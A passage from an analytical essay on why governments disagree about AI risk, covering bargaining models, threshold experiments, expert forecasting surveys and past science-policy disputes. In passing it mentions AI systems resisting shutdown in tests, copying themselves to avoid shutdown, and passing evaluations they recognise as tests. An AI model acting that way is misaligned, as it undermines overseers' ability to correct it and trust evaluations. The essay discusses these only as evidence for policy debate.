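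Two governments that want an agreement and expect each other to keep it may still fail to reach one, because several possible agreements would be better for both than a race and each government may prefer a different one. In a 1991 article on global communications, the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that states often agree that they would gain from cooperation but fight over which arrangement to adopt, and that power largely decides the result.

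For AI, one possible deal would freeze each country's computing power at its present level, and another would set the same ceiling for both. The freeze would preserve the American lead, while the common ceiling would remove much of it. Suppose the freeze is worth 4 to the United States and 2 to China, and the ceiling is worth 2 to the United States and 4 to China. If both governments put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, a race is worth −1.2 to each, so both prefer either deal to a race. But each has a reason to hold out for the deal that favours it, and they can't settle which to choose by estimating the risk more accurately.

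An unequal deal also needs more evidence if both states are to keep it. The threshold was 13.3% when joint restraint gave each state 3. A state that gets 2 will keep the deal only if it puts the risk at 20% or more, while the state that gets 4 will keep it if it puts the risk above 6.7%. A government that objects to the terms of an AI treaty may therefore also say that the evidence isn't strong enough, and both objections may be sincere.

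### Which states press for limits

The political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta proposed a simple way to predict what states want from environmental agreements, based on how vulnerable each country is to the damage and how much it would cost that country to prevent it.

| | Restraint costs little | Restraint costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Very vulnerable | Pusher, which presses for strict rules | Intermediate, which wants protection but worries about the price |
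| Less vulnerable | Bystander, which has little at stake | Dragger, which resists strict rules |

The United States and China belong on the right. Chatham House reports that private AI investment in the United States reached $110 billion and that China's AI investment was set to reach $98 billion in 2025. Whether they are intermediates or draggers depends on how vulnerable they think they are. Evidence of danger could turn a dragger into an intermediate, but the state could become a pusher only if restraint became cheaper.

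The European Union has few leading AI companies, so it would be expected to push for safety. It passed the first comprehensive AI law, although Chatham House notes that France and Germany, citing competitiveness, successfully lobbied to weaken its rules for the most general models. The EU has since turned away from safety under pressures that all give it more to lose from restraint, so the change fits the grid fairly well.

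Developing countries fit the grid less well. Most have no frontier AI industry to restrain, so they would be classed as pushers or bystanders, but many mainly ask for access to the technology. One explanation is that they depend on American or Chinese systems and would also lose out if those countries slowed down. This is plausible, but it makes a country's losses from restraint hard to measure independently of what its government says it wants, and the grid could then be used to explain almost any position after the fact.

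The grid also works better for some dangers than for others. Poorly defended countries may be especially vulnerable to AI-assisted cyberattacks. Every country would be vulnerable to an AI system that escaped human control worldwide, so countries would differ only in the cost of restraint. We should then expect the strongest calls for limits to come from countries that have no AI industry and don't expect to benefit much from anyone else's.

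### When more information makes a race more dangerous

Research on technology races suggests that knowing how far a rival has got is only sometimes safer, although governments often assume that it is. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model in which competing teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. They found that teams may take less care when they know too much about each other's progress, an effect that Roussel and colleagues describe as an information hazard. A team that knows its rival is just behind can see that a small cut in safety might decide the race, and it would have less reason to make that cut if it didn't know the rival's position.

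*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between states for a dangerous military technology. In the model, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close should compete more. Races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Information about rivals is therefore likely to do most harm when they are close and a small lead is decisive, which is how many people describe the race between the United States and China.

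A scientific assessment of what AI can do may also show governments how close their rivals are. For example, governments can use the UN panel's count of notable models by country to see who is ahead. A government that sees its lead shrinking may decide to take more risks.

Secrecy may not make an AI race safer. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states don't know what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. She thinks a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, replies in effect that speed is the problem, because competitors are already cutting corners on safety. Kreps is mainly worried about war and Brundage about accidents as well, so openness could make war less likely but accidents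 more likely.

### Whether the race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are reasons not to race. Supporters of a race say that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, so the United States can't let China build it first. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and consider what would follow.

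First, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished. The United States could avoid this only if China didn't understand what was at stake, in which case there would be no need to race; if the project stayed secret, which is unlikely given its enormous data centres; or if China thought it could win the race itself, in which case the United States would have no lead that gave it time to work on safety. Second, a system that could defeat the world's armies would be extremely dangerous if people lost control of it, and the rapid progress needed to build it would leave little time to learn how to control it. Third, even a controlled system would give whoever ran it enough power to overthrow American democracy, which the race was supposed to protect.

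The paper concludes that states are in an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma. In its example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The last two payoffs are swapped in the printed table. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. Verification would therefore not need to be close to perfect.

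But this conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and argue that a "non-negligible" chance of disaster is enough to make both states prefer restraint. In the game at the start of this section, a 5% chance of catastrophe, which is hardly negligible, still leaves both states in a prisoner's dilemma. Their argument holds only if the combined danger is large compared with the advantage of winning, and many people who want to race would probably dispute that it is.

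The paper also gives an example in which a government that accepts the danger races anyway. Suppose the United States thinks that building a superintelligence carries a 10% chance of human extinction, but that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will. If it regards Chinese domination as just as bad as extinction, it will build the system. A more accurate estimate of the extinction risk would change its decision only if that estimate were above 20%.

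*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. AI research can't establish how likely that war is. The chance that China would attack American data centres, for example, depends on what Chinese leaders fear and what they think they could get away with. Two governments could therefore agree on everything the UN panel reported about control and still disagree widely about the total risk of racing, which includes the risk of war.

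Fearon, writing in the same collection as Kreps, questions whether winning the race would bring such a decisive advantage. He argues that even a country with AGI couldn't rely on destroying a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, since it couldn't test the plan and the rival could use decoys and other countermeasures. If he is right, a country that lost the race could still deter an attack, which weakens the case both for racing and for attacking a rival's project. Karl Mueller, also in the collection, adds that stability depends on what leaders believe, so a government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might still strike first.

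### Known and unknown limits

The games so far give governments a probability of catastrophe. In practice, governments may know that going too far would bring disaster without knowing how far is safe. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation by having 400 students in Germany play for real money in groups of ten.

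Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each player €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, a catastrophe cost each player €15. The players first proposed a target for the group and pledged how many chips they would buy, but the pledges were not binding. They then bought their chips in private.

In one version, everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips. A player's fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6, so buying them was clearly worthwhile if the others did the same. In a second version, only the loss was uncertain, and it could be anything from €10 to €20. In a third, only the limit was uncertain, and it could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. In a fourth, both were uncertain.

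| What the players knew | Average target proposed | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit and the loss | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Only the limit | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Only the loss | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made no significant difference to cooperation, but uncertainty about the limit destroyed it by turning a game of trust into a prisoner's dilemma. When the limit could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction was worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also got €0.05 from the chip itself, but an expensive chip cost €1. The same chip was worth €2 to all ten players together, so the group should have bought it, though no player had a selfish reason to.

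Players were also less honest when they didn't know the limit. About four in five bought fewer chips than they had pledged, while 98% of those who knew the limit bought at least as many as they had pledged. The groups that didn't know the limit proposed higher targets than the groups that did and then bought about half as many chips, so ambitious promises were a poor guide to what they would do.

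Narrowing the range of uncertainty helps only if the range becomes very narrow. Barrett and Dannenberg repeated the experiment with smaller ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. No group avoided catastrophe when the limit could be anywhere from 135 to 165 chips, or from 140 to 160, but four in ten groups did when it could be anywhere from 145 to 155.

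In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether a warning could help groups reach a threshold when they started out uncertain where it was. Groups of six contributed money over ten rounds towards a threshold that could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. The wider range had no significant effect. The narrower range raised contributions, and seven of the ten groups given it reached $120, the middle of the range, compared with three of the ten groups that had no warning. With so few groups, that difference in success could have been chance. Only two of the groups given the narrower range contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed reaching the threshold.

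If governments behave like these players, research on where AI becomes dangerous should help cooperation more than research on how terrible the result would be. Proposed thresholds for computing power vary widely, which suggests that scientists are far from the precision these players needed.

The experiments may even make cooperation look easier than cooperation on AI would be. The players were students with a few euros or dollars at stake, and none of them gained anything by being ahead of the others. A player who bought too few chips saved a little money, whereas a government that ignored a limit on AI might hope to dominate its rivals. But governments can punish each other, which the players couldn't. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest trade restrictions against countries that stay out of an agreement. In the race game above, a penalty of 2 on a state that raced alone would remove the temptation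 to break an agreement, however small the risk of catastrophe. It would be difficult to find anyone able and willing to impose such a penalty on the United States or China.

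## Disagreement that politics does not explain

Governments with no conflicting interests might still disagree about AI risk, because experts who represent no government disagree about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports estimates from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, put it at 0.38%. The institute rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

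### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers suspected that the two groups hadn't talked for long enough. So in April and May 2023 the institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI, mostly safety researchers. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The institute published the results in 2024.

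| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, before the discussions | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, after the discussions | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
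| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The discussions had little to do with even the small change in estimates. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously. Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap well, since each side could state the other's best arguments well. Both sides agreed that very capable AI was coming, but they disagreed about how soon, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

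The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

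That figure is less discouraging than it sounds. A consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she puts the risk at 0.1%, she can't think there is more than a 10% chance that she will one day put it above 1%. The sceptics therefore had to expect small changes, but a surprising result could still change their estimates a lot.

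More worryingly, the two groups wanted different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment, the research on making AI systems do what people intend. The sceptics wanted evidence of new lethal technologies or of AI systems trying to gain power. They generally assumed that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants reasoned from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. A research programme could easily satisfy one group without changing the other's views.

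The study was small, and the institute chose people because they disagreed, so it doesn't show how divided experts are in general. The participants also had some interests at stake. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that worries about AI risk, paid for the project and suggested many of the concerned participants, and friendships or careers may have influenced people on both sides. But none of them had to protect a country's lead in AI or answer to voters.

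AI may not be unusual in this respect. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents on a shared study whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

Before the UN panel existed, Bommasani (2025) argued in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that AI has bodies that gather evidence but none that builds scientific consensus, and proposed that the field's largest conference take on the task. A better forum might help, but the 2023 project suggests that good discussion alone won't resolve the largest disagreements.

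### The expert surveys of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a larger panel of AI experts and superforecasters, and on some questions the two groups now give similar forecasts. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The general public said 35%.

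Experts and superforecasters have also moved closer on how important AI will be overall. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how panel members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. Between mid-2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap halved in nine months, probably because both groups had watched AI improve. Most individuals changed their forecasts little, however, with 74% staying within one level of their earlier rating.

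AI experts, the more worried group, have also been more accurate than superforecasters about AI progress in the short run. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared forecasts from the 2022 tournament with what had happened since. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts 24.6%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had also been further off than experts over the previous 18 months. But in the tournament, people who did well on the short-term questions were as worried about existential risk as people who did badly, so a government can learn little from this record about whom to believe about the long run.

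Any single estimate of catastrophic risk that governments ask for will also depend heavily on how "catastrophe" is defined. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that its panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that an MIT-led study asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI, and that they judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. For the institute's panel, a catastrophe meant the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, while in the MIT-led study a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy was enough.

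The definitions probably don't explain the whole difference. If the 18 risks in the MIT study were independent, there would be at least an 85% chance of some catastrophe by 2030. The risks surely overlap, which lowers that figure, but it is still hard to reconcile with the estimate from the institute's panel. Those experts gave only a 62% chance, by 2050, of a disaster that either caused $100 billion in damage or was much less deadly than the MIT study's catastrophes. The MIT study's experts didn't agree on priorities either. Only 26.8% of them named the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, among their top three concerns.

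Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. The other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty, so picking one expert wouldn't remove the uncertainty.

### When honest people have to agree

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people can't disagree about a probability if they have the same prior and their current opinions are common knowledge. A prior is the set of beliefs a person holds before seeing any evidence. Opinions are common knowledge when each person knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows this, and so on. The result holds even if they don't show each other their evidence.

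Suppose two analysts both start with a 50% probability that an AI system is dangerous. Each privately runs a test that gives an alarming result 80% of the time if the system is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is safe. One gets an alarming result and moves to 80%, while the other gets a reassuring result and moves to 20%. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other's test found. The two results cancel out, and both analysts return to 50%.

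If the second analyst had started at 1%, the same exchange would have left the two at 50% and 1%, and neither would have made a mistake. More evidence would help, since each alarming result multiplies the odds of danger by four for both analysts. After three alarming results and no reassuring ones, the first would be at about 98% and the second at about 39%.

The gap in the 2023 project was much larger. To move a sceptic from 0.1% to 25%, the evidence would have to be about 333 times as likely if AI was going to cause a catastrophe as if it wasn't. In the example, that would take five alarming results in a row. A concerned participant who started at 25% and interpreted the same evidence in the same way would end up more than 99% sure of a catastrophe.

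In practice they might interpret it differently. The common prior in Aumann's theorem includes beliefs about how likely each result would be if the system were dangerous or safe. When a model resists being shut down in a laboratory test, a worried researcher may see what she would expect from a dangerous system, while a sceptic may think the artificial test caused it. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly raise the possibility that participants who heard the same answer to a question would imagine different events behind it. Shared evidence normally leads people to agree eventually, but it may not if they disagree about what it means.

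*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. It adds that obstacles to sharing data can also make it hard for people to know each other's honest estimates. The forecasters came fairly close to knowing each other's honest estimates, because they stated them openly and had little reason to lie. Their disagreement therefore probably came mostly from different priors. Governments also have different priors, and a rival can't tell a government's honest opinion from what that government wants others to hear.

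Fearon's claim that rational states disagree only because each has private information also depends on a common prior. Without one, two governments could share all their information and still disagree. Under Aumann's theorem, persistent disagreement therefore shows only that at least one of the conditions has failed, not that a government is acting in bad faith.

### Why the evidence leaves so much room

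Priors matter most when evidence is weak, as it is for severe AI risk. No AI system has ever permanently escaped human control, so nobody can estimate its likelihood from past cases. Jackson and colleagues describe disagreement in the field over both the possible paths to catastrophe and the probability of each step. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay published in 2024 and reposted in 2026, argues that such estimates don't come from any validated method and may be little more than guesses. This criticism applies equally to low and high estimates.

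Testing AI systems does less to settle these disagreements than one would hope. If models that recognise a test pass it whether or not they are dangerous, further passes add no evidence that a model is safe. Failures are more informative, although a sceptic can still blame the design of the test.

Results also go out of date quickly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continues, the tasks will become three to eight times as long in the year between the panel's reports. A government shown a year-old finding, whether alarming or reassuring, could reasonably answer that it no longer applies.

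These problems create the panel's evidence dilemma, that "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late" to act on it. The dilemma is especially severe when people disagree as the forecasters did, because the demonstration that would convince a sceptic may be much like the accident that a worried person wants to prevent.

Smaller accidents could help settle these disagreements. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity, while others were less confident. The break-in at Hugging Face was an actual warning event. But governments can learn from a small accident only if it comes before a large one, and experts disagree about whether it will.

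The dilemma also can't justify acting on every frightening idea. The essay on risk probabilities accepts that the dilemma is real, but points out that governments have to set priorities and give little attention to risks such as an alien invasion. They need some evidence to treat AI risk more seriously than that, and the dispute is over how much.

### How much evidence is enough

How much evidence a government should want depends on which mistake it fears more. Philosophers call the danger of making such a mistake inductive risk, meaning the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim on incomplete evidence. Suppose that holding AI back unnecessarily costs F, and that failing to hold it back when it is dangerous costs M. If restraint works, a government should choose it when the probability of danger, p, satisfies

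p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If one government thinks that missing a real danger is four times as bad as a false alarm, it should act when it puts the probability of danger above 20%. If another thinks it is 99 times as bad, it should act above 1%. Suppose both start at 0.5% and run the test from the earlier example. After one alarming result, both are at about 2%, and only the second government acts. The first waits until a third alarming result raises its estimate to 24%. The two governments have the same prior and the same evidence, and both reason correctly.

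The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys can support either policy. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% if AI progresses rapidly and 2% if progress is slow. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* says that rapid progress could also prevent over a million deaths from diseases that can't currently be eradicated and add ten years to life expectancy. A government will fear acting too late if it stresses the risk of catastrophe, and losing lives to unnecessary delay if it stresses the health benefits.

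Some people think the government's authority over its citizens should also count. The essay on risk probabilities argues that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This amounts to treating false alarms as a serious harm. An opponent could reply that a government that allows a dangerous technology also imposes the danger on people who reasonably object to it.

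Others refuse to weigh the costs. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of "red lines" for AI to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some dangers as intolerable rather than as risks to manage. A government that takes this view of losing control of AI won't wait for a precise probability. By contrast, IDM reports that many risk frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, which makes the decision depend on a probability that experts dispute.

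Two governments with very different estimates of the risk could still want the same policy if both thought that even the lower estimate was too much risk to accept. One of the sceptics in the 2023 project said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another participant thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

Scientists could try to avoid this problem by reporting probabilities and leaving governments to decide what to do, which is roughly what the UN panel's mandate asks. The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that values enter earlier, when scientists classify the evidence. In her main example, pathologists looked at the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which slides showed cancer. Counting doubtful slides as cancerous will raise more false alarms, while counting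 them as healthy will miss more real dangers.

AI researchers make similar choices when they decide whether a model's odd behaviour in a test counts as resisting its operators. The UN panel's consensus rule also reflects such a choice, since it reduces false alarms but means missing some real dangers. Douglas's argument matters most where evidence is ambiguous, as it is for loss of control. Most slides are clear, so scientists can't simply reach whatever conclusion they like.

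### Testing the political explanations

Governments can therefore disagree without having conflicting interests. In practice their interests do conflict, and F and M will usually include national advantage as well as values. An American official might, for example, count a lost lead over China as part of the harm from a false alarm. But an observer who blames interest for a particular disagreement still needs evidence beyond the fact that the policy suits the government.

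Almost any policy can be made to look self-interested in hindsight. If the United States rejects limits on computing power, this can be read as protecting its lead, but a proposal to freeze computing power at present levels would have protected its lead too. China's support for UN rules looks like an attempt to slow the Americans down, but opposition would have looked like an attempt to keep inspectors out. Statements by companies can be read in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei as putting the chance of human extinction from AI within the next few decades at 25%. Someone who sells AI might be expected to play down the danger, but critics can say that alarming claims advertise how powerful his product is. A position is not evidence of self-interest if the opposite position would have been taken as evidence of it too.

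Interests also depend on beliefs about the risk. Whether a country gains from racing depends on how likely the race is to end in disaster, as the threshold in the race game showed. Saying that a government races out of self-interest therefore assumes that it considers the risk low enough or expects its rival to race anyway. Evidence could change its policy by changing what it thinks its interests are, and it would then make little sense to ask whether evidence or interest was responsible.

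People within a state also want different things. At the 2023 summit in Britain, Vice President Kamala Harris said that the United States wanted to address the full range of AI risks, including threats to humanity as a whole. Her successor, JD Vance, told the Paris summit in 2025, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." Bommasani quotes both to show how politics affects the summits. The United States led the world in AI both times, so its position alone can't easily explain the change. Presidents, generals and AI companies may each describe their own preferences as the national interest, and an explanation that mentions only "the United States" leaves out how one group's preferences prevailed.

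Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and security, have good answers to some of this. They can say that speeches commit governments to little and that both administrations wanted America to stay ahead of China. They can also say, as Kenneth Waltz did, that their theory describes the pressures on states and not every decision. A state that ignores those pressures will tend to lose ground to its rivals, and its leaders will learn or be replaced. This defence is reasonable for a theory about centuries of European wars but weaker for AI, where the important decisions may be few and states may not have time to learn from their mistakes.

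The realists' best answer is that, because experts disagree, a government that wants to go ahead can always find a respectable one who says the danger is small. The government then takes this advice because it serves its interests. This is more plausible because politicians tend to read evidence in line with their existing views. If states disagreed mainly for honest reasons, their estimates of the risk should have little to do with how much they stand to gain from AI. If the governments with most to gain are consistently the least worried, the realists are probably right, although those governments might also have learned from building AI that the danger is exaggerated.

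To test an explanation based on interests, researchers have to define a state's interest before seeing what the state does, using things that others can measure, such as its share of computing power, its distance from the leader and its military rivals. The explanation would be weaker if a leading state accepted a burdensome limit after a new finding while its lead and its rival's conduct stayed the same. A realist might reply that the finding had changed the state's interest, but would then be conceding that evidence can change policy without any change in relative power. The explanation would also be weaker if two states in nearly the same position kept taking opposite views, or if a trailing state took the lead and still asked for common rules.

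People who attribute disagreement to weak evidence should meet the same standard. They can always say the evidence wasn't yet strong enough, which makes their explanation as hard to disprove as a realist's explanation based on a flexible idea of interest. The Forecasting Research Institute addressed this problem by having participants say beforehand which findings would change their minds and by how much. A government could do the same by announcing, for example, which test results would lead it to support a limit on AI. If those results came in and the government raised a new objection, weak evidence would no longer be a believable explanation for its position.

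## Three earlier disputes that science was asked to decide

Disputes over AI are too recent to show how they end, but three older disputes have run long enough. They were about hormones in beef, nuclear tests, and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In each, governments asked scientists for an answer that would help decide policy. The effects of the evidence differed greatly across the three. Comparing who changed position, and what else had changed by then, gives some idea of when evidence helps.

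### Beef hormones

Many North American farmers give cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The European Community, which later became the European Union, began to restrict the practice in 1981. By the end of the 1980s it had banned the use of these hormones to promote growth and refused to import meat from animals treated with them. The United States and Canada said the meat was safe.

Science had a better chance of settling this dispute than most because trade law gave it a formal role. A World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty that took effect in 1995 requires governments to base their food-safety measures on a risk assessment. It also requires them to have sufficient scientific evidence to keep those measures, unless the measures are provisional.

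The United States and Canada complained to the WTO, whose Appellate Body ruled in January 1998. Its ruling, *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)*, gave governments a good deal of freedom. They don't have to show that a risk exceeds some minimum size. They may rely on a minority of qualified scientists and consider the danger that farmers will misuse a drug. But a risk assessment must reasonably support the measure, and Europe had none that did. Most of the studies it cited had found five of the six hormones safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. Others showed that the hormones could cause cancer but hadn't looked at residues in meat. There was almost no evidence on the sixth hormone. The United States and Canada had material on it but refused to submit it, saying it was confidential.

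The most helpful evidence for Europe came from George Lucier, one of the experts at the hearing. He estimated that about 110,000 of every million women in Europe and North America would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating meat from cattle treated with oestrogens as prescribed. The Appellate Body calculated that this could mean 371 cases among the EU's 371 million people. (It applied a figure for women to the whole population, so half that number would be closer.) It decided that one expert's opinion, not based on any study of residues, couldn't outweigh the studies that had examined them. Even if everyone had accepted Lucier's estimate, some governments would have called a one-in-a-million risk trivial, and others would have objected to taking it for cheaper beef.

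The first WTO panel to hear the case suspected Europe of protecting its farmers, because Europe had too much beef and its farmers used these hormones less than their North American competitors did. Europe also allowed unlimited residues of two growth-promoting drugs in pork but no residues of the added hormones in beef. The Appellate Body agreed that this difference was unjustifiable but rejected the suspicion of protectionism, because European farmers couldn't use the hormones either and scandals over black-market veterinary drugs had made consumers anxious. This is a fair reading of how the ban began, but the ban may last partly because it also suits farmers.

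Both sides could claim to have won. The European Commission (1998) welcomed the ruling and pointed out that it reversed two of the panel's three conclusions. USTR's summary, *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*, emphasises the panel's finding that the ban had no basis in science. Europe kept the ban. On 26 July 1999 the United States suspended trade concessions worth $116.8 million a year, and Canada suspended a smaller amount, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*. These suspensions meant punitive tariffs on other European goods.

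Europe also commissioned more research. In 1999 its scientific committee concluded that one hormone, oestradiol, causes cancer and that there was too little evidence to judge the other five. A 2003 law therefore banned oestradiol permanently and the others provisionally. Europe then argued that it had complied and that the sanctions should end. In October 2008 the Appellate Body overturned a panel's criticism of the new ban, and also its criticism of the United States for keeping the sanctions. The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat* (2008) reports that the EU welcomed the first decision and regretted the second. Both the ban and the sanctions were still in place after ten years of litigation.

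A trade deal ended the dispute in 2009. The EU opened a duty-free quota for high-quality beef from cattle not treated with hormones, at first 20,000 tonnes a year and later 45,000, and the United States lifted its sanctions in stages. In 2019 the EU agreed to reserve most of the quota for American producers. The deal did not require either side to change its view of the science, and the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2014) found that the ban remained in force and that the two sides still disagreed about the evidence.

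The 1998 ruling didn't change the policy partly because it answered a narrower question than the one in dispute. It found that Europe's assessments didn't support the ban, which left Europe free to look for a better assessment, and it didn't decide how much risk Europeans should accept. The WTO also can't repeal a law. It can only let other countries make the law more expensive to keep. European governments preferred a cost of $116.8 million a year, which fell mostly on exporters of other products, to telling voters that they had to accept the meat.

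The two sides were military allies, so a dispute over scientific evidence can last for decades without a struggle for power. Values and domestic politics explain this dispute better.

### The nuclear test ban

By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout from nuclear tests had created pressure for a ban. The United States wanted a way to detect cheating before it signed one, while the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would be spies. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) traces the negotiations in detail. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that experts study how to police a ban. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, at first refused, saying that a test ban was a political matter rather than a scientific one. He soon agreed to a meeting of experts, but the Soviets expected it to be a formality before a treaty, while the Americans wanted to use it to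 find out whether a treaty was feasible.

The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Scoville says in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account written for the CIA, that the Soviets generally made detection look easy and Western delegates stressed the difficulties, as each side's interests would suggest. But evidence changed some Soviet positions. When three Western scientists used more than 200 measurements of past explosions to show that the sound of a test didn't carry nearly as far as Soviet theory predicted, the Soviets accepted the Western conclusions with minor changes. They also accepted, in principle, control posts and inspections on Soviet territory.

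Underground tests were the hardest problem, because the debris stays buried and the tremor can look like an earthquake. The experts had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT). The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 control posts, while two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify most explosions down to one kiloton. The experts settled on a British plan for 160 to 170, which would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. That would leave 20 to 100 suspicious events a year for inspectors to investigate. The experts didn't agree on who could order an inspection.

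Formal negotiations began in October. In January 1959 the Americans returned with data from new tests in Nevada. The data suggested that 10 to 15 times as many earthquakes as they had thought could be mistaken for an explosion of a given size, so the agreed network would be reliable only above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, raised the estimate of events that could be mistaken for explosions from 20–100 a year to 700–3,000. Another American, Albert Latter, calculated that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity might weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300.

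The Soviets refused to consider the new data because the instruments were not the type the experts had specified. This was a weak objection, but they later made better ones. Only two of the eight underground explosions had produced enough seismic data to be useful, and fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded them were calibrated well enough to measure their size. A second group of experts met in late 1959 and couldn't agree on a joint conclusion, so the Americans, British and Soviets each wrote their own. More research had made the dispute worse, much as Sarewitz would have predicted.

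In hindsight, the Soviet optimism was closer to the truth. Romney had told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales put the real number at approximately zero. The American estimates may have been honest, since there was very little data and American research soon corrected several of them. But the errors mostly favoured caution about a treaty, and opponents such as the physicist Edward Teller used the doubt to argue against one.

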